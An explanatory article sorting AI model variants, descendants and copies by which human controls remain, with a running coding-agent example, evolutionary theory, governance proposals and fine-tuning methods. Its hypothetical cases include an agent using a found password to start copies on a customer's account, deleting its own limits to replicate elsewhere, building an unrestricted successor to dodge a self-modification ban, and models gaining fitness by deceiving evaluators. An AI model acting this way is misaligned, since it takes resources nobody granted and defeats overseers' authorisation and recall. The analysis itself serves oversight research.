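# Classifying AI model variation, self-modification and replication by degree of human control

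## What are model variants, descendants and copies?

AI systems can change and multiply in several ways. Engineers can retrain a system or rewrite its instructions. An AI system may write part of the code for the next model. A search program may generate many altered versions and keep those that score best on a test. A system might also copy itself to another computer with nobody in charge, though experiments are needed to show how close present systems come to this. One way to sort these processes is by what people still decide (which changes to try, which to keep, which copies may run, and when to stop them), which gives four classes.

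- In human-directed model variation, people choose the change, make it, and decide whether to use the result.
- In governed descendant creation, an AI system does part or all of the work on a successor, and people authorise that successor before it runs outside testing.
- In automated candidate search, a program generates and selects variants without approval of each one, inside limits and by a score that people set.
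- In uncontrolled replication, systems create running copies or descendants that no accountable person authorised or can reliably stop.

The four names are descriptive labels, not fixed terms in the literature. Authorisation means permission from an accountable person or body to run a given system with stated resources and powers. Some cases fall between classes and need explicit tests, but the parts of a system need describing first.

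### Weights, harness and instance

For example, a company might sell a coding agent. When a customer reports a bug, the agent reads the code, writes a fix, runs the tests and returns the result.

The agent is built around a model, which consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. The weights are stored in a file that does nothing by itself. To turn the model into an agent, the company needs a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, memory, tools and the ability to act. This company's harness supplies a standing instruction to write a test for every repair, opens the files the model requests, runs its commands, and stores notes between sessions. An instance is one running copy of the model with its harness. On a busy morning the company may run several hundred instances, all started from the same weights and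 harness code.

Each part can change while the others stay the same. If the company trains the model further on a year of its own repairs, the weights change, and the agent may behave differently on any task, even one that nobody had in mind. If the company instead adds a tool that publishes code straight to live servers, the weights stay the same, but the agent can do damage that it could not do before. A new line in the instructions can change the agent's behavior within minutes. Each of these changes produces a variant, a system that differs from an earlier one in its weights, harness, instructions or stored memory. Stopping one instance does not change the others.

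Memory is the source of variation that people most easily overlook. Two identical instances will become different if each keeps notes on its own customer. After a month, a company running several hundred such instances will have several hundred slightly different agents that no engineer designed.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

Suppose demand doubles and the company's servers start two hundred more instances. The company can now do more work, but no single agent has become better at repairing code. This is the simplest form of replication, which here means creating another working instance. Biologists and artificial-life researchers use the word more narrowly. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, an overview of attempts to build lifelike processes in software, uses "replication" for copying the genetic information and "reproduction" for making a new offspring. The broader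 sense is more useful for AI systems, since a copied weights file matters mainly once a person or program runs it. Replication in this sense covers altered copies as well as identical ones.

Altering a system does not necessarily add to the number of instances. An engineer may make the change, or the agent may make it, for example by rewriting its own standing instructions. A change the agent makes to itself is a self-modification.

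Building a successor produces a new system that exists alongside the old one for a time. The company might train last year's weights on new material, move the old harness across with a few repairs, and call the result version 2. Version 2 is a descendant of version 1 because it inherits some of version 1's weights, code, instructions or memory. Systems linked in this way form a lineage. A descendant is also a variant if it differs from the earlier system.

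Finally, a change may improve a system's ability to make further improvements. If the agent speeds up its own file search, it repairs code faster, which is an ordinary improvement. If it instead rewrites the software the company uses to produce and test new versions of the agent, every later round of development could take a week instead of a month. When a system's improvements keep increasing its capacity to improve, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. This process doesn't require more running copies, just as starting two hundred new instances doesn't require greater ability.

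### Why copying alone is not evolution

People who worry about AI systems that copy themselves often speak of "evolution", of which copying is one ingredient. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals in a population differ; different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations. In 1978 he restated the last principle in terms of traits, so that offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. The later wording is easier to apply. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that if tall parents have more offspring and height is heritable, tallness will spread even if it brings no advantage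 in the next generation.

A thousand identical coding agents do not evolve, because they have no differences for selection to act on. If each agent keeps its own notes, the agents come to differ, but later agents do not inherit those differences if the company wipes the notes after every session. If the notes are passed on but every agent leaves exactly one descendant, no variant becomes more common. Selection begins to change the population when the notes are passed on and agents with certain notes leave more descendants than agents with other notes.

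Even this can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher Samir Okasha that also applies to the example. Suppose cautious agents leave more descendants on average, and descendants of cautious agents tend to be cautious. The cautious agents with many descendants may still run on servers that reset the notes, while those that pass their caution on have few descendants. Both correlations then hold, but caution does not spread. Okasha therefore requires a single positive covariance between the number of offspring a parent has and the average character of those offspring. Selection can also hold a mixture of types steady, so that all of Lewontin's conditions are met and nothing changes. The three principles are therefore a good guide but not a strict definition.

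Speed of copying counts as well as number of copies. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that each split into two, with no difference in how many offspring an individual leaves, except that one type goes through the cycle faster. The daily growth factor λ of each type solves

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over ages x in days, l(x) is the chance of reaching age x, and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. A type that splits after one day gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. A type that splits after two days gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Starting from one individual each, ten days produce 1,024 of the fast type and 32 of the slow. An agent variant that merely starts copies of itself sooner would crowd out its rivals at the same rate, whether or not it repaired code any better.

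Evolution can occur even when copying is inexact. On Godfrey-Smith's account, parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. Evolution can also act on variation that isn't random, such as changes that a person or program intended as improvements. A lineage of AI agents that deliberately edit their own instructions could therefore still evolve.

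If engineers train twenty variants and delete nineteen, they have culled a population, which Godfrey-Smith treats as only part of the evolutionary process. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) observes that forms of selection are routine in current AI but heritable variation is not naturally present, since many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate variation on their own. That seems right about a weights file but less convincing about an agent with a harness, because stored notes and instructions can vary from one instance to the next and pass to later ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches Darwinian evolution with selection among existing model or agent variants, and Lamarckian evolution (the inheritance of characteristics acquired during life) with learned improvements that later models or agents inherit. The coding agent's notes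 belong with the Lamarckian kind.

None of this specifies who is in control. Godfrey-Smith remarks that biology doesn't need a sharp line between natural and artificial selection. Selection by a dog breeder or by a hard winter can satisfy Lewontin's principles. But the line matters a great deal for AI. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his co-authors Müller and Steels have separated "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call this distinction especially useful but expect it to remain hard to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. In a breeder setting, a score that people chose plays the role of reproductive success, whereas if copies run and multiply unsupervised, whatever is good at getting copied spreads.

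### From self-reproducing machines to the intelligence explosion

The theory of machines that build machines is older than the AI industry. In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how to design very complex machines for hard scientific and engineering problems. According to the history *From Idea to Reality*, he treated self-reproduction and evolution as means to that end. He was also puzzled that machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, which suggests that machines can only build simpler machines, even though living things clearly don't have this limit.

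His answer was a machine with three units and a tape that carries a coded description of a machine. A building unit reads the description and constructs what it describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit directs the other two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the tape. Because the tape serves both as instructions and as material to copy, the description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

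The design also allows for heredity, because an error on the tape passes to the next machine. Most such errors would leave that machine unable to reproduce, but an error in the description of some additional device would change the device and leave reproduction intact. Von Neumann thought this ability to inherit mutations distinguished the machines that interested him from a growing crystal, which also makes more of itself. He argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive. A single machine and its tape would have taken up about 200,000 cells in the grid he used for his detailed design. The first computer implementation, a simplified one, came in 1995.

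Nils Aall Barricelli got evolution running on a computer much sooner, by starting from elements that could already reproduce. In 1953 he worked night shifts on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His model was a strip of squares, some holding whole numbers. In his earliest version, worked out by hand on graph paper, a number n copied itself into the square n places along, to the right or left according to its sign. When two numbers landed in one square, the rules put a different number there, which served as a mutation. This gave him reproduction and heritable variation, but he was disappointed that the numbers adapted without ever becoming anything more than numbers. More interesting patterns appeared once he required each number to have a "helper" nearby before it could reproduce. In 1959 and 1960 he made competing patterns play a simple board game for the contested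 squares. In several runs play improved over the generations, though not consistently, and in one run a parasite evolved that disrupted its host's progress. Barricelli's work is evidence against the idea that evolution, once it starts, must produce ever more capable machines.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently good machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. The better-known version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage reproduced in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine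 as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But Good called it the last invention people need make only on condition that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

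The first steps of the argument are hard to fault. But an intelligence explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next one much harder to find, and Good doesn't argue for that in the famous passage. He doesn't mention copies there either. His machine designs a better machine, unlike von Neumann's, which reproduces by following instructions on a tape.

Later writers drew this distinction more sharply. *From Idea to Reality* distinguishes standard-replicators, which reproduce, from evo-replicators, which can also evolve, and maker-replicators, which can manufacture things besides themselves. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, the geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022) objected that this popular book on AI discussed self-replication only as part of recursive self-improvement. He accepted that recursive self-improvement might cause problems, but wrote that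 "it is not replication". He recalled a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He replied that this could not happen unless computers learned to replicate entirely without human intervention and kept getting better at it.

Bodmer's point is roughly sound as a statement about Darwinian evolution. But he also holds that without replication computers can never threaten human existence, unless they start a nuclear war by accident. That does not follow, because a machine of the kind Good described could become powerful through better design while remaining a single machine, and any danger it posed would not depend on replication. Improvement and replication can also happen together. A coding agent that trains a better version of itself and starts it running has done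 both, and how the case is classified depends on who, if anyone, authorised the new system and can stop it.

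## What separates controlled from uncontrolled change?

Five questions separate the four classes. They apply to any change in an AI system and to any new copy of one.

- Proposal: which person or program proposes the change?
- Standard: who sets the standard for keeping it?
- Authorisation: who permits the result to run?
- Resources: who grants its computing power and its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and accounts that give it access to other systems?
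- Recall: can someone trace every descendant and stop it?

In the company that sells the coding agent, different people may hold these powers. An engineer proposes a retrained version, the product team sets the pass mark, a release manager authorises it, an administrator issues its keys, and the operations staff keep the list of running instances. One power can fail while the other four still work. Recall can fail because the operations staff have a working off switch but don't know that an instance exists, or because they know about it but can't access the machine it runs on.

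| Class | Proposal | Standard | Authorisation | Resources | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed model variation | People | People | People, for each version they use | People | Yes |
| Governed descendant creation | An AI system, alone or with people | People, sometimes with AI help | People, before the successor runs outside testing | People | Yes |
| Automated candidate search | A program | People set the score and the program applies it | People permit the search as a whole, inside limits | People set a budget | Yes, for every candidate |
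| Uncontrolled replication | Any person or program | Any person or program, or simply whatever spreads | Often nobody accountable | Often taken, or granted for another purpose | Often unreliable or absent |

A case belongs in the bottom row if either authorisation or recall fails. Authorisation covers stated resources and powers, so a system that uses any other resources is unauthorised. For example, a copy running on an account that nobody granted is unauthorised, even if a manager approved the same software for the company's own servers.

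### Why a program can search without people losing control

An engineer who tries three changes a week and a program that tries 200 in a night differ mainly in how many ideas they test. Neither affects customers until a result goes into service. Automating how changes are proposed or judged therefore doesn't by itself take control away from people. People lose control when they lose the power to authorise a change, allocate its resources or recall it.

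Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, builds this split into a formal model. Let yₙ(t) be the abundance of program n in generation t. The next generation is

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t),

where Qₙₘ is the probability that parent program m suggests descendant n, and fₘ, the "fitness" of m, is the amount of computing that people allot to m's descendants. Harris treats Q as outside human control, since people can run a program but cannot choose what it will suggest. He leaves f in human hands, because people, at least for now, control the computers. Suppose the coding agent suggests a careful successor nine times in ten and a reckless one the tenth time. People cannot change those odds, but they can set f to zero for the reckless successor, and its line ends there.

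In the equation, though, the reckless successor still runs once, even though it leaves no descendants. Harris points out that if a single program of zero fitness could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome could be ruinous even in a population whose fitness converges on its maximum. Cutting off a bad system's computing afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for refusing to run it. This is a good reason to treat authorisation separately from resources, and to require it before a successor leaves testing.

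People who control only which programs run must choose from the successors that the programs suggest. If each program suggests exactly one successor, fitness can change in any way from one generation to the next, and can even fall to zero. Harris gets a better result by assuming that fitness has an upper bound and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps its parent's fitness and makes only further copies of itself. Average fitness then converges on the highest value that any reachable program has. A company can roughly approximate locking by keeping its old versions on file, so that a bad successor never replaces the only good one.

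Even then, a system with high fitness may behave badly. Harris considers two ways of setting fitness: by performance on a computing task, or by human judgement, for instance after talking with the system. He then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators, and that these evolve independently. Under the same assumptions, selection drives both to their highest reachable values. He provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. If he is right, replacing human judgement with an automatic test could sometimes make the process safer.

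An automatic test can still measure the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agent-directed evolution, in which agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them, and decide how many to try. If the evaluation target is wrong, trying more variants only makes the agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

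In both results, people can still refuse a system but lack good information about what they are accepting. This is a serious problem because authorisation can become a formality, as when a release manager signs off 200 winning variants a day without understanding any of them. The remedy is better testing and a slower queue, which the company can still impose on these variants but not on a copy it cannot find.

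Harris's simple model assumes that programs don't communicate or adapt their designs to what people or other programs do. It also assumes that people set f, the amount of computing a program's descendants receive. This last assumption fails in uncontrolled replication, because once a system can obtain its own computing, f becomes whatever its descendants manage to get.

Obtaining computing resources matters so much because software cannot copy itself unaided. In his 1999 thesis on artificial life, Tim Taylor distinguished reproduction that happens through physical laws alone from "assisted" reproduction, which needs auxiliary machinery. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that he classed DNA as assisted because it needs enzymes to copy it. An AI agent needs a processor, storage, electricity and usually an account with a provider of all three. Whoever controls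 these can stop the copying without understanding how the agent works.

The same book, a survey of physical machines that reproduce, describes a "broadcast architecture", in which the replicating units carry no blueprint and wait for instructions from a central source. Replication stops when the broadcast stops. Many AI agents work similarly. If an agent sends every request to weights on a company's servers, the company can disable it by refusing the requests, wherever the agent's own program is running. If the agent has its own copy of the weights on another machine, it carries its blueprint with it, and the company has to reach that machine to disable it.

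### How published schemes draw the line

The best-known division is between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define in an abstract reproduced by the Living Library, a collection of research on governance. In a breeder scenario, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open environments and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

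The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich drew a similar line between domesticated and "feral" AI. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. The two camps disagree about whether breeding stays safe, but they largely agree on what would end human control of it. Boudry writes that it would end if AIs reproduced autonomously, without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the ability to replicate with heritable variation opens up the ecosystem scenario.

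The breeder scenario covers three of the four classes, since people control reproduction in all of them. In that scenario people also set the selection criterion, but they can hold one of these powers without the other. If the coding agent copies itself to a stranger's server to score better on the company's own repair test, the change is uncontrolled, because people set the criterion but no longer control reproduction. If several companies sell coding agents and customers drift towards the fastest, the change is still controlled, because each company can shut its own agent down even though nobody imposed speed as a criterion. Control of reproduction is therefore the better guide. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, supports this emphasis with its foremost recommendation, that the reproduction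 of AI systems stay under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete".

Rana and Singh propose to turn the distinction into an assessment that a regulator could carry out. They would examine the model together with the agentic system around it, and look for five properties:

- autonomous replication, or the creation of instances;
- heritable persistence of prompts, memories, tools, code, policies or adapters (small sets of added weights that adjust a model);
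- mechanisms for variation, such as rewriting, further training, merging models or making new tools;
- selection pressures, from benchmarks and rewards to market performance, survival or evasion;
- access to an environment, through browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or the workflows of institutions.

They cite Continual Harness as a sign that such assessments are becoming urgent. This agent can refine its own prompt, helpers, skills and memory during one continuous run, and can combine these refinements with updates to the model.

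These properties measure how readily a system could evolve, not whether anyone controls it. A search through variants of the coding agent inside a closed test environment may have the first four properties in full, and the company can still end it with one command. An exact copy of the agent on a hijacked server, with its memory wiped after every session, has replication and access to an environment. It cannot evolve, but it is still out of control. The five properties are most useful for judging where losing control would do the most harm, because a population that varies and inherits can adapt to attempts to remove it.

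Rana and Singh's thresholds for release decisions deal with control directly. Their ban on unsupervised self-deployment would protect authorisation, and their ban on autonomous acquisition of cloud computing would protect resources. Signed and revocable variants would help with both authorisation and recall. Rana and Singh also want prespecified shutdown tests in conditions the system has not met before, sandboxed execution (running the system in a closed environment) and independent logs of its riskier actions. Developers of high-impact systems would keep lineage records of prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. These records are demanding to keep, but recall depends on them, because a company that finds a dangerous line in an old set of instructions needs to know which running agents inherited it.

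All of these thresholds allow an agent to propose its own changes, which is the focus of a common definition of self-evolving agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of agents built on large language models, requires all three of its conditions to hold. Some signal of success must direct the changes, the changes must persist across sessions, and the agent must have "autonomous control", meaning that it decides when to evolve and what to modify without a person approving each step. A memory that stores every conversation does not qualify because no signal of success directs what it stores. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, does not qualify because people remain involved in changing it. Voyager, an agent that writes reusable skills for itself, meets all three conditions.

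In this definition, "autonomous control" means that the agent proposes changes and partly sets the standard they must meet. Lin and colleagues still let human designers set outer limits, such as guardrails and the bounds of the search. A self-evolving agent can therefore belong to automated candidate search or to uncontrolled replication, depending on whether those limits hold.

The same analysis identifies a condition that the limits must meet. Lin and colleagues write the agent's state as θ, which includes its weights, memory, tools and architecture, and describe its evolution as

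θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ),

where τ is the record of what happened during a step, r is the feedback, and f is the update rule (not Harris's fitness). In some agents, parts of f are themselves parts of θ, so the agent can rewrite the procedure by which it changes. Any permission check built into that architecture then becomes one more thing the agent can alter. A cap on helpers written in the coding agent's instructions gives weak assurance if the agent can edit those instructions. The same cap set as a quota on the cloud account, by an administrator whose credentials the agent lacks, is much stronger.

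Other recent schemes sort systems mainly by how far improvement feeds back into itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) classifies systems by four categories of improvement and by how fully the improvement loop is closed. In the most closed loops, agents design and train their own successors. Humans could still decide whether those successors run, so even a fully closed research loop could remain governed descendant creation.

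*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change: local improvement, which lasts for one episode; persistent adaptation, which carries into later use; and recursive development, which changes the procedures for generating, evaluating or admitting future updates. People can still reject updates if the coding agent improves how it generates or evaluates them, but if it changes the procedure for admitting them, it may remove the step where people would do so.

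*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to the approach taken here. It treats recursive improvement as a process that can take place across a whole system of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers, and it requires any description of a strongly autonomous version to specify how much people are involved and at which steps. A single scale of autonomy understates the importance of where people are involved. A process with people at every step except release is more dangerous than one with people only at release, even though it has more human involvement in total.

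### Why self-modification is the wrong place for the line

Self-modification occurs in both controlled and uncontrolled change, so a rule that AI systems must never change themselves, though easy to state, would not separate the two. In governed descendant creation, the coding agent may redraft its standing instructions and give the draft to a release manager, who approves it before customers use the new version. In automated candidate search, it may try 50 versions of its notes overnight in a test environment and keep the one that scores best. In uncontrolled replication, it may delete the instruction that limits it to the company's servers and then start copies elsewhere. Only human-directed model variation involves no self-modification, because people choose the change and make it.

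The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" doesn't distinguish controlled from uncontrolled change. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives it a purely structural meaning, that the process of improvement refers back to itself. A company whose model helps design its successor fits that description, although neither model alters itself.

The formal definition of self-modification shows what a ban on it would miss. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an agent follows a policy π, the rule by which it chooses its actions. Each action has two parts,

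aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁),

where ǎₜ is an ordinary action in the world and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the agent will follow next. An agent that always picks πₜ₊₁ = πₜ never modifies itself. A strict ban amounts to allowing only one policy, which gives back the standard kind of agent that cannot change its initial policy.

But such a ban restricts only the second part of the action. Writing and starting a program are ordinary actions, so they belong to ǎₜ, which the ban doesn't restrict. The coding agent could obey the rule and still build and start a second agent with different instructions, more tools and no such rule. An altered system would then be running even though the coding agent never modified itself. This is a large loophole for an agent whose job is to write and run software.

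Nayebi (2026) includes "corrigible progeny" among the conditions for a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown. Under this condition, any sub-agents or successors that the agent constructs must also respect shutdown commands. This usefully extends recall from the agent to its descendants, but it doesn't cover authorisation or resources. A successor that would obey any shutdown command might still be running on a stolen account, without the knowledge of the people who would give the command.

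A rule that covered only new successors would leave the opposite gap, because an agent could get permission to run and then gradually edit itself into something nobody would have permitted. An authorisation could list what may change without another approval, which is more workable than requiring approval for every edit because the coding agent adds to its notes all day. The company might let the agent change its notes on a customer's code freely, but require approval for changes to its standing instructions, tools or weights. The rule would then apply to any running system, whether it was built new or edited from an old one.

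### Six cases of the coding agent

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the agent, training its existing weights further on a narrower set of examples, and the company decides to use the result. This is human-directed model variation because a person chose the change and carried it out, and people decided whether to use it. It remains in this class even though training software does the arithmetic and the engineer cannot predict every effect of the new weights.

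In another case, the agent drafts a training recipe, specifying the data, the settings and the order of the steps, and a person approves it. This counts as governed descendant creation only if a person also authorises the finished model before it runs outside testing, because the model may differ from what the recipe led people to expect. If the training software deploys the model automatically with only the recipe approved, nobody has authorised the system that is running.

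Generating 200 variants of the agent's instructions in a sandbox and scoring each on a set of known bugs is automated candidate search. The search is controlled even though nobody approves each variant, because an engineer chose the scoring method and the budget, the sandbox cannot reach customers' systems, and a single command stops all 200 variants.

If the same search promotes its winner to production, the live service that customers use, without human approval, the case becomes uncontrolled replication. The variant and its score haven't changed, but the variant now has powers that no accountable person gave it. The cause may be only a faulty setting in the release software. The variant is on the company's own servers, its origin is logged, and an engineer can probably remove it within minutes. The case still belongs in this class because the classification is based on which kind of control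 failed, not on how much damage resulted.

The company could have allowed automatic promotion in advance. For example, the winner might go to 1 per cent of customers for a day, with instructions, tools and permissions otherwise unchanged, and the system would revert to the previous version automatically if errors rose. If an accountable person has approved such terms, the promotion is authorised, and the process remains an automated search with a limited trial at the end. Permission to deploy "whatever scores best" is much weaker, because it doesn't specify which system may be deployed or what powers it may have. The more freely the search can alter the agent, the tighter the terms must be to count as authorisation.

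The agent may also start up to 20 helpers to share a large job. Each helper has the agent's weights, most of its harness, and a task that the agent wrote for it. The helpers are therefore descendants, even though they work beside the agent and don't replace it. This is governed descendant creation under a standing authorisation, because an accountable person approved up to 20 helpers, with known tools and permissions, before any of them ran. Any helper beyond that limit would be unauthorised, even if it was useful.

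To protect the company, the cap also has to apply to the whole lineage, and something outside the lineage has to do the counting. If the cap only limits each agent to 20 helpers, and helpers may start helpers of their own, the first level can have 20 instances, the second 400 and the third 8,000. That makes 8,420 in all, without any agent breaking the rule.

Finally, one of the helpers finds a customer's cloud password in a file and uses it to start copies on the customer's account. This is uncontrolled replication, even if there are only two copies, they are identical and they do useful work, because the company didn't authorise them and the customer didn't agree to provide the computing power. The company's off switch may not reach them either, since its operations staff have no record of the account. The helper may have been looking for a faster way to finish its assigned repair, but its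 motive doesn't change the classification. It also doesn't matter that the customer left the password in the file, because access to a password doesn't include permission to use it for every purpose.

### Release on purpose, and change by thousands of people

If a person deliberately releases a replicating system, the replication becomes uncontrolled with the first copy that goes beyond that person's authority or reach. The person chose and started the system, but could authorise it only on machines they had the right to use. Copies that spread to other people's computers have no such permission, and once the person can no longer stop them, recall is also lost. The decision to release the system matters a great deal for assigning blame, but it does not restore control over the copies.

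Freitas and Merkle illustrate the missing power with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. He lacks what they call an external veto, a way to disable the replicators from outside. As a model of good practice, they cite the rules for BattleBots, the televised contests between armed robots, which required a robot to cut all power to its motion and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. A company could design its agents on the same principle, so that each copy stops unless the company renews its key every hour. The company could then stop a lost copy without having to find it.

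They also describe an embedded veto, a switch inside the replicator that blocks reproduction under set conditions. Their example is the "terminator" genes meant to keep genetically modified crops from spreading, though these had only limited success. For AI systems, either kind of veto works best against accidents, because a person who wants the system to spread can leave the veto out or remove it before releasing the system.

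The other hard case involves many separate changes rather than a single act of release. A developer publishes a model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model, and thousands of people download and alter it. One trains it on legal documents, another merges it with a different model, and a third removes its refusals of dangerous requests. Each change, taken alone, is human-directed model variation, because a person chose it, made it, decided to run the result and can switch off the computer it runs on.

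The variants look different as a group, because the developer cannot list them, let alone recall them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that some variants perform in ways that make people more likely to reuse, refine or deploy them. These variants leave more descendants, which creates a kind of selection that nobody designed, in an ecosystem of machines and humans. By the criterion of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, this has one mark of an ecosystem scenario, since the selection arises from an open environment. But it lacks autonomous reproduction, because a person still has to make and run each new variant.

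The best approach is to classify the running systems and describe their lineage separately. A variant stays in the human-directed class while an accountable person has authorised it and can stop it. If one of the thousands of owners gives a variant the means to copy itself and loses track of the copies, those copies are uncontrolled replication, but the other variants are not. Once the developer publishes the weights, no one can recall the lineage as a whole. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw in the original, no one can remove it from every descendant, even though each descendant has an owner who can stop it.

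## How do people make variants of a model?

The company behind the coding agent, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can make a variant in five common ways: full fine-tuning, low-rank adapters, distillation, merging and compression. In each case a person picks the starting model and the procedure, but the methods differ in how much of the original model they keep.

### Retraining all the weights, or adding a few

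In full fine-tuning, an engineer lets the training software adjust every weight. The new version keeps the old architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and starts from the old weights, so it usually keeps most of the old abilities. The engineer chooses the examples, the size of each adjustment, the number of training steps, and which of the versions saved during training to keep, but doesn't choose the value of any individual weight.

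The result is a complete new weights file. Storing and running a separate file for every customer is expensive. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adapters, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. An adapter avoids this expense by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra numbers, which the software adds to them.

A model keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. For one such matrix W₀, the adapted version is

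W = W₀ + (α/r) B A,

where B and A are two thin matrices that training fills in, r is their narrow dimension (the "rank"), and α is a number the engineer picks to scale the update. Suppose W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, the example values in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. B has 4,096 × 8 entries and A has 8 × 4,096, so the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter. The saving comes with a restriction, because a rank-8 update can change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning has no such limit.

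An adapted model keeps all of its parent's weights. The engineer makes the same choices as in full fine-tuning, and also sets the adapter's rank and decides which matrices get one. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The engineer can also merge the adapter into the weights permanently, which produces an ordinary weights file with no sign of how it was made. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had created hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models.

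### Distillation, merging and compression

In distillation, an engineer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student can be much smaller than the teacher or have a different architecture. It learns the teacher's behaviour on the chosen prompts, but its starting weights come from its own base model. A student built on an unrelated base is therefore not a descendant of the teacher in the sense used here, however closely it imitates the teacher. The engineer chooses the teacher, the prompts, and which outputs to discard. People rely on discarding outputs to keep unwanted traits out of the student.

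Merging needs no training at all. The engineer takes two models of the same shape and combines their weights, most simply as a weighted average:

W = λ W₁ + (1 − λ) W₂,

with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, and a certain weight is 0.20 in the first model and 0.40 in the second, the merged model has 0.26 in that place. Averaging works best when both models come from the same base, because otherwise the same position in two files may do unrelated jobs. The merged model inherits from two parents. A person picks the parents and λ (though a search program can do this too) and then has to test the result, since the formula gives no hint of which abilities will survive.

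Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Another method, pruning, removes the weights that seem to matter least. The engineer wants the same behaviour in a smaller file, and decides how much precision to give up and how large a drop in test scores to accept. Compressed copies are very common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg report that 13 of the 18 models derived directly from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face were quantised copies.

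### Narrow training with broad effects

People who make variants have a good deal of control over the procedure but much less over the result. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

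They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control suggested that insecure code produces the effect only when it appears to betray the user.

How often the model misbehaved depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was about 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, though still high for behaviour that appeared nowhere in the training data.

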